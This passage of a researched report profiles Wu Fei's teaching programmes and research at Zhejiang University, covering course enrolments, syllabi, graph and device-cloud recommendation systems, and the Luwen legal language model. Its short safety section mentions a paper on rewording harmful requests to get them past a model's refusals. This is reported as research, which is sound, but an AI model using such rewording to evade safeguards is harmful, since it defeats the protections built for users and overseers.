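The university book is the first in a series. Pan chairs the editorial board, Wu is one of its two secretaries, and Huang Tiejun and Li Bo, Wu's deputies in the Working Group, are members. The board planned 25 books on theory and ten on practice, including two on AI ethics. The ministry had asked for AI textbooks in 2018, and the leaders of its own expert group organised these. Wu's role in the series is better evidence of his influence than his title in the group, though only of influence over how universities carried out a policy, not over the policy itself.

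An online course with almost the same name as the textbook began in November 2018, before the book existed. Chen lists the enrolments for each term:

| Term | Enrolled |
|---|---|
| Nov 2018 – Jan 2019 | 21,109 |
| Mar – Jun 2019 | 17,238 |
| Sep 2019 – Jan 2020 | 18,879 |
| Feb – Jun 2020 | 29,191 |
| Sep 2020 – Jan 2021 | 6,665 |
| Mar – Jul 2021 | 19,741 |
| Oct 2021 – Jan 2022 | 13,244 |
| Mar – Jun 2022 | 9,101 |
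| Sep 2022 – Jan 2023 | 8,506 |

Enrolment over the nine terms totals 143,674. The first seven terms account for about 126,000, so the nomination form's figure of "nearly 150,000" in 2021 was too high. Enrolment peaked in spring 2020, when the pandemic had closed Chinese campuses, and by late 2022 it was less than a third of that. Chen doesn't say how many students finished, but in free online courses it is usually a small share.

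Wu's most important national teaching role is probably in the "101 Plan", a ministry pilot to improve undergraduate computing courses. It began at 33 universities in December 2021, at the suggestion of the American computer scientist John Hopcroft. The ministry's education department chose twelve core courses and gave each a lead university. Wu leads *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能引论), with 40 teachers from fifteen universities.

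His team divided the subject into 61 points, each meant to take one hour to teach. Machine learning gets twelve hours, deep learning nine, knowledge and reasoning eight, and search and reinforcement learning seven each. The remaining eighteen go to computability, game theory, ethics and safety, hardware and applications. The syllabus is broad and rather traditional. Older methods based on logic and search take up a large share of the hours, and the outline of May 2023 doesn't list large language models as a topic, though ChatGPT had come out half a year earlier.

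### AI for every undergraduate

Zhejiang University's newer course, *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能基础), does include a chapter on language models. The course became compulsory for undergraduates who entered in 2024. It has three versions: A for science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, B for the social sciences, and C for the humanities and arts. Students may choose a harder version than the one for their subject. Ji reports that nearly 3,000 students took the course in 58 classes in spring 2025.

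Unusually, only a few of the 67 teachers came from computer science, and the rest worked in fields as distant as archaeology and environmental science. Mao Ruohan, a museum specialist who had never formally studied AI, spent five or six hours preparing each 90-minute class. The leader of version C used him to test whether the team's materials were ready, reasoning that they were if Mao could teach from them. In another class, with Wu in the audience, a professor of environmental science explained machine learning by comparing each step to buying and cooking food.

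This arrangement solves a shortage of specialist teachers. Before the course existed, at least a dozen colleges had telephoned Wu to ask for computer scientists to teach their students. It is unclear whether the arrangement works as well as teaching by specialists. The university could compare the marks of students taught by computer scientists with those of the other students, since the classes use common textbooks, exercises and exams. Ji describes full classrooms at eight in the morning and students who moved up to a harder version of the course, but reports no marks.

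The university surveyed 901 randomly chosen first-year students between September and December 2024. About 86% had never studied AI, and around 95% thought they needed to. The survey measured demand for AI teaching, not how much students learned from it. Most of the students had apparently not studied Wu's school textbook or anything like it, even though it had come out five years earlier, the university is one of China's best, and schools in its province use the book most widely.

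### What Wu has said about AI

In September 2022 Wu said that research and teaching should feed each other, because students who find that existing algorithms can't solve a real problem start looking for new ones. Explaining the compulsory course to Ji in June 2025, he said that universities should teach what society needs, and that it made no sense for everyone outside to be talking about AI while students had no way to learn it. He expected the course to create new demand from other subjects as students found uses for AI in their own fields.

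By May 2026 Wu was talking more about what students make with AI than about their knowledge of it. *Artificial intelligence reshapes education at Zhejiang University* (Zhejiang University, 2026) reports his description of the Future Learning Center, a four-floor building where students work on projects such as a fruit-picking robot. He wanted the centre to help students find an interest, build skills and then develop their own project.

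His views on AI's risks are harder to find. The 2020 article gives a collective position, and he spoke on AI ethics at the campus event in October 2026. The university also helped draft a reference framework on the ethics of AI in education that year, but the university's account doesn't name the drafters.

The 101 Plan syllabus may be the best guide to what Wu thinks students should know about risk. "Cultivating ethical awareness" is one of its four stated aims, and ethics and safety get three of the 61 hours. The topics are largely technical and include trustworthy AI, explaining how a model reaches its results, and attacks on algorithms and defences against them. The State Council's 2017 list of dangers was wider and included lost privacy, changes in employment and strained international relations, none of which appears in the outline. But Chen's slides give the module only one line, so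 the lectures may well cover more.

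## How did the research direction change under Wu?

While Wu was building courses, his research moved away from matching pictures with text. His team worked on very large graphs, then on systems that divide work between servers and phones, and most recently on language models for single professions. The dates of the team's prizes roughly indicate when it worked on each topic, though prizes usually come some time after the work.

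| Year | First or special prize from | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Chinese Institute of Electronics | computing platform for very large graph neural networks |
| 2022 | Ministry of Education | device-cloud platform for graph neural networks |
| 2024 | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | AI platform for the justice system |
| 2024 | Zhejiang Province | models that work together in specialised fields |
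| 2025 | Zhejiang Province (teaching) | AI textbooks and courses |

The university's page on the team dates the electronics prize to 2021 in its prize table and to 2022 in Wu's biography. The right year is 2021, because the Chinese Institute of Electronics lists the project among its winners for that year. The biography mentions the ministry's 2022 prize just before this one, so its writer may have repeated the date by mistake.

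### Joining data with knowledge

The thinking behind the later work dates from January 2017, when Zhuang, Wu and colleagues argued in *Challenges and opportunities* that machine learning should use human knowledge as well as data, and that this would make AI more robust, more general and easier to explain. They expected AI to move from shallow computation to deep neural reasoning, from models that learn only from data to models that also follow logical rules, and from systems built for one task to more general intelligence.

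One common way to add a rule to a neural network is to penalise the network for breaking it:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{rule}}$$

For example, a program might read the facts of a case and predict both the charge and the article of law. $L_{\text{data}}$ measures its errors on past cases. $L_{\text{rule}}$ grows when the program predicts theft but cites the article on fraud, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that mismatch counts. The rule can help train the program even on cases with no recorded verdict.

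By November 2019 Wu was placing more emphasis on causation. In the abstract of his Hong Kong talk, he observed that big data research focused on finding associations, and argued that AI should also infer what caused an outcome. He wanted to combine logical reasoning, statistical learning and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), but the abstract doesn't include a method.

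An invented example shows why the difference matters. A hospital gives a drug mostly to its sickest patients:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

A program that looks only for associations would conclude that the drug does harm. A causal estimate asks what would happen if everyone took it, so it weights each group by its share of all patients:

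$$P(Y\mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $X$ is the treatment, $Y$ is recovery and $z$ is severity. Half the patients have severe illness, so the estimated recovery rate is 70% with the drug and 60% without it.

The correction works only if someone recorded severity. If no one did, researchers can sometimes use an "instrumental variable", something that affects who gets the drug but has no other influence on recovery, such as which doctor was on duty. Wu co-authored a paper on such variables, *Networked Instrumental Variable for Treatment Effect Estimation With Unobserved Confounders* (2025). Kun Kuang, a team member who specialises in causal AI, co-wrote it and nearly all of Wu's other causal papers from 2024 and early 2025 in dblp, so the speciality may be more Kuang's than Wu's.

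*Towards Data-And Knowledge-Driven AI* (2025), a survey by Wenguan Wang, Yi Yang and Wu, returns to the 2017 agenda. It covers neuro-symbolic computing, which combines neural networks with symbols and rules that people can read. Wu's stated aim had hardly changed in eight years. But a survey mostly collects other people's methods, so it is weak evidence that his own team had built many such systems.

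### Graphs with Alibaba

A graph neural network learns from the links between things. In an online shop, the shoppers and products are nodes and the purchases are links. Each node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v$, and in every round the network mixes it with the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_v + W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After three rounds, a shopper's vector carries information about what else buyers of the same items bought. Wu's 2008 retrieval method also used a graph, but it had no trained layers like these.

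Size is the main difficulty, since a popular product can have millions of buyers. Systems therefore usually sample only a few neighbours per node in each round. With ten per node, three rounds involve at most 1,110 neighbours.

Zhejiang University, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Alibaba Cloud shared the 2021 prize. Wu was the first-named winner and Hongxia Yang of Alibaba the second. Yang had already published a platform for graphs with potentially billions of items. Paper Digest's *AliGraph* (2026) ranks that work among the most influential papers of a 2019 data-mining conference. The prize list doesn't connect Yang's platform to the winning one, but Alibaba clearly had a graph platform before the award. The partnership continued after the award, as Wu was still publishing on graph systems in 2025 with Jingren Zhou, the third-named winner.

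### Dividing the work between server and phone

Device-cloud collaboration is meant to combine a server's ability to run a large model with a phone's access to its user's latest clicks, which reach the server late. The phone itself can run only a small model.

The Alibaba side probably started this line of research. *ECLM* (2023), a paper on a related system, cites a 2021 study of device-cloud learning by Yang and five others, not including Wu. Wu then joined Yang and sixteen others on a survey of the field, *Edge-Cloud Polarization and Collaboration* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

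Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DUET*, give the clearest account of how the two sides can share a task. Wu was the last author and two co-authors worked at Alibaba. The system recommends films as follows:

1. The server trains a small recommendation model on data from all users. It also trains a second network, the generator, whose output is a set of weights for the small model's last layers.
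2. Each phone gets a copy of the small model. The early layers, which turn clicks into features, stay fixed.
3. When a user opens the app or refreshes the page, the phone sends the latest clicks to the server.
4. The generator turns those clicks into new weights for the last layers, and the server sends them back.
5. The phone puts the new weights into its model and makes the recommendations itself.

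For layer $n$, the generator first computes $e^{(n)} = L^{(n)}(E(S))$, where $S$ is the list of clicks, $E$ is an encoder that all layers share and $L^{(n)}$ adapts its output to that layer. Two more layers then expand $e^{(n)}$ into the weights. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, trains the model again on each phone. This takes longer, and it can go wrong because a few dozen clicks are very little to learn from.

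The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a film the user watched above one the user didn't. On a million film ratings, a model called DIN scored 0.908 with or without fine-tuning and 0.923 with DUET. Two stronger models gained at most 0.005. Fine-tuning took at least a minute, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for DUET, but the DUET figure is too low because it covers only the transfer of about 34 kilobytes over a very fast 5G connection. On the slowest 4G connection they considered, the transfer would take 6.7 milliseconds, and a real network adds further delay. DUET would still be far faster than fine-tuning.

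Lv and colleagues tested DUET on public data, not in one of Alibaba's apps. DUET also gives up some of the privacy people expect when a model runs on their phone, because it sends their recent clicks to the server. Lv and colleagues suggest sending a compressed version of the clicks instead.

By 2025 the server had a language model. *Collaboration of Large Language Models and Small Recommendation Models for Device-Cloud Recommendation* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes LSC4Rec, a system in which the server's model proposes 50 products based on slightly old clicks. The phone's model ranks the same 50 using the newest clicks, and the system combines the two sets of scores. The paper has co-authors from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, but none from Alibaba.

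The phone then checks whether the list has gone stale by measuring how far each product moved between the two rankings:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\left|\text{pos}_{\text{server}}(u)-\text{pos}_{\text{phone}}(u)\right|$$

If the server ranks four products A, B, C, D and the phone ranks them B, A, D, C, each product has moved one place and $c$ is 1. If the phone reverses the list, $c$ is 2. If $c$ exceeds a set threshold, the phone sends the new clicks to the server and requests another list.

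When its data were two clicks old, the server's model alone ranked the user's next Amazon beauty product in its top ten 2.00% of the time. LSC4Rec raised that to 2.48%. With fresh data, the server's model alone would have reached 4.00%, so LSC4Rec recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the delay. It recovered 16% on toys and 9% on Yelp's business reviews. One table in the paper mistakenly repeats the beauty scores for toys and Yelp, which contradicts the main results.

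*Cloud-Device Collaborative Agents for Sequential Recommendation* (2025), a later paper, criticizes most such systems for using a fixed pattern of cooperation and adapting poorly to different users. The criticism applies more to DUET, which contacts the server at the start of every session, than to LSC4Rec, in which each phone determines when to contact the server.

### Luwen, a language model for law

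Zhejiang University formed a research consortium in August 2023 to build language models for particular subjects. According to *Zhejiang University’s “Zhihai Series” LLMs for AI-powered Courses in Vertical Domains*, a page on a Peking University site, it released Sanle for AI education, Luwen for law, Jinpan for finance and Dayu for accounting. The series has the same name as the teaching platform, Zhihai.

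Luwen is the best documented. Yiquan Wu, a team member who works in the law school, led its development, and Wu Fei is the last author of its technical report, *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team started from Baichuan1-7B, a general Chinese model with seven billion parameters, and changed it in three ways.

They first continued the model's basic training, in which it learns to predict the next word, on 200 gigabytes of text. Only a fifth of this was legal text, because they wanted the model to keep its general abilities.

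They then trained it on 100,000 questions and answers, 30,000 of them about law. Many of the legal ones had to be made from court records. For each type of task, people wrote sample questions and the steps a good answer should follow, and ChatGPT expanded the questions into more than 100 templates. ChatGPT also wrote the answers, using the facts and the real verdict. In one example, a man had bought other people's bank cards and identity cards over WeChat, and the answer names the offence, obstructing credit card management, and the article that defines it. At least 35,500 of the 70,000 general examples also came from collections of ChatGPT or GPT-4 output, so a good deal of Luwen's training data came from OpenAI's models.

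Finally, they connected the model to a library of laws, cases, textbooks, document templates, past exam questions and common legal queries. A program uses keywords to pick the relevant part of the library, searches that part by keyword and by meaning, and gives the model the results along with the user's question. The search by meaning works much like Wu's early retrieval methods. The team can also update the library when the law changes, without retraining the model. This is a modest form of knowledge guidance, because the model is given the rules but can still produce answers that break them.

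The tests covered 2,490 criminal cases and 2,108 questions from the judicial exam:

| Share correct | Luwen | GPT-3.5 | GLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of law | 35% | 22% | 22% |
| Charge | 31% | 12% | 28% |
| Sentence | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| Judicial exam | 18% | 22% | 11% |

Luwen did best on articles and charges but trailed GPT-3.5 on sentencing and the exam. Its exam score is poor. Random guessing would score 25% on four-option questions with one right answer, and about 7% on those where any combination of options could be right.

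It did better at writing. Human graders gave it 84 out of 100 for answering legal questions, against 38 for GPT-3.5. Its leads were smaller for summarising documents (72 to 67) and reasoning towards a verdict (54 to 43). Each test had only 40 or 50 items, and the lowest possible score was 20. The large lead on legal questions may come more from the library than from the training, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare the model with and without the library.

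The GPT-3.5 version in these tests dates from June 2023, almost three years before the report, so the results are not evidence that Luwen would beat a general model from 2026. Wu Fei also co-authored a 2025 evaluation of two newer models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on legal reasoning.

The university's page lists more than 130,000 uses of Luwen. The Chinese term for "uses" refers to visits, not people, and the page has no figures on how often Luwen's answers were right.

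### Education and science

The work on education includes WisdomBot, a model tuned on knowledge about AI, and a 2025 study of how a homework-help chatbot affected middle-school pupils' learning. Another 2025 paper uses language models for cognitive diagnosis, which estimates from a student's answers which skills they have mastered.

In chemistry, Wu has co-authored papers on retrosynthesis, which starts from a molecule and works backwards to ingredients a chemist can buy. *RetroOOD* (2024) examines how well prediction programs perform on reactions unlike those they were trained on. Two other papers from that year concern manuscripts from the Dunhuang caves in north-western China. One presents a language model for studying the texts, and the other combines language models with optimisation to piece together torn fragments.

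### Safety work

Safety is a small part of the output. For early 2025, dblp lists 27 separate papers, at least one of them by a namesake. Three of the 27 deal directly with false or harmful output from language models. One describes fine-tuning models to give more factual answers to legal questions. *Rewrite to Jailbreak* studies how rewording a harmful request can get it past a model's refusals.

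The third, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, is about alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but training for one aim can damage another. They can mix the training data for all three, or train separate models and merge them. In its simplest form, merging adds up the changes that each training run made to the original weights $\theta_0$:

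$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ set how much each trained model $\theta_i$ counts, so developers can adjust the balance without training again.

An earlier paper, from 2024, used detailed feedback from AI to find and reduce hallucinations in models that describe images. A model hallucinates when, for example, it mentions a dog that isn't in the picture.

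The most widely used safety project is a platform for detecting AI-generated media, which Yongwei Wang built with Zhejiang's state broadcaster. Wang lists AI safety and media forensics among his interests on his academic site. The university says the platform has run more than a million checks. That shows demand, but it doesn't measure how often the platform mistakes a real photograph for a fake one.

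### How much of the change was Wu's?

The new research partly added to the old work rather than replacing it. In 2024 Wu was still publishing on video retrieval and on models that combine images with text, and several members of his team specialise in such models.

The 2017 agenda was at least as much Pan's as Wu's. Pan co-wrote the paper, which appeared in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017). The domain models are also hard to reconcile with the agenda's prediction that AI would move away from specialised systems. The team might reply that each of its models starts from a general one.

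Industry shaped the middle period, since Alibaba had a graph platform and had published on device-cloud learning before Wu did. Public money also supported the work, and DUET's funders included two national programmes, Zhejiang Province and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Other team members have had grants from Huawei, Ant Group and the State Grid. AMiner, a site that automatically compiles publication records, lists 36 papers by Wu with Hongxia Yang and 29 with Shiliang Pu of the camera maker Hikvision. These counts are rough, because the site also credits him with co-authors in animal science.

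Other groups made similar moves. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Ant Group won the electronics prize for graph analysis in 2022, a year after Wu. A project on "smart courts", led by the national courts' IT centre, won in 2021, three years before his team's prize for legal AI. Peking University's Legal AI Laboratory described its own legal AI system in November 2023, and Fei, Zhang and colleagues released another open model with their paper *InternLM-Law*. China's highest court introduced its own model in November 2024, but *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) notes that it was not the first for the country's judiciary. On its own page, Zhejiang University attributes the shift towards domain models to the rise of generative AI as a research topic.

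Wu's influence is easiest to see in the choice of subjects. Law, finance and AI education match the mixed courses he was promoting, and the models share the teaching platform's name. The work on phone systems and law also emphasizes making large and small models work together. In a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Yiquan Wu (2025) described this combination as the step after an earlier period of "one model, one task".

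The work described above is that of Wu's team, and the institute's research as a whole may have been quite different. No list of the institute's members is available, so the closest comparison is with other computer scientists at the university. Yin Jianwei, who became dean of computer science in 2026, won the electronics prize in the same year as Wu for software that combines online services. Ren Kui won it in 2023 for work on data security and privacy. Neither project resembles Wu's, but it is unclear whether either man belonged to the institute.
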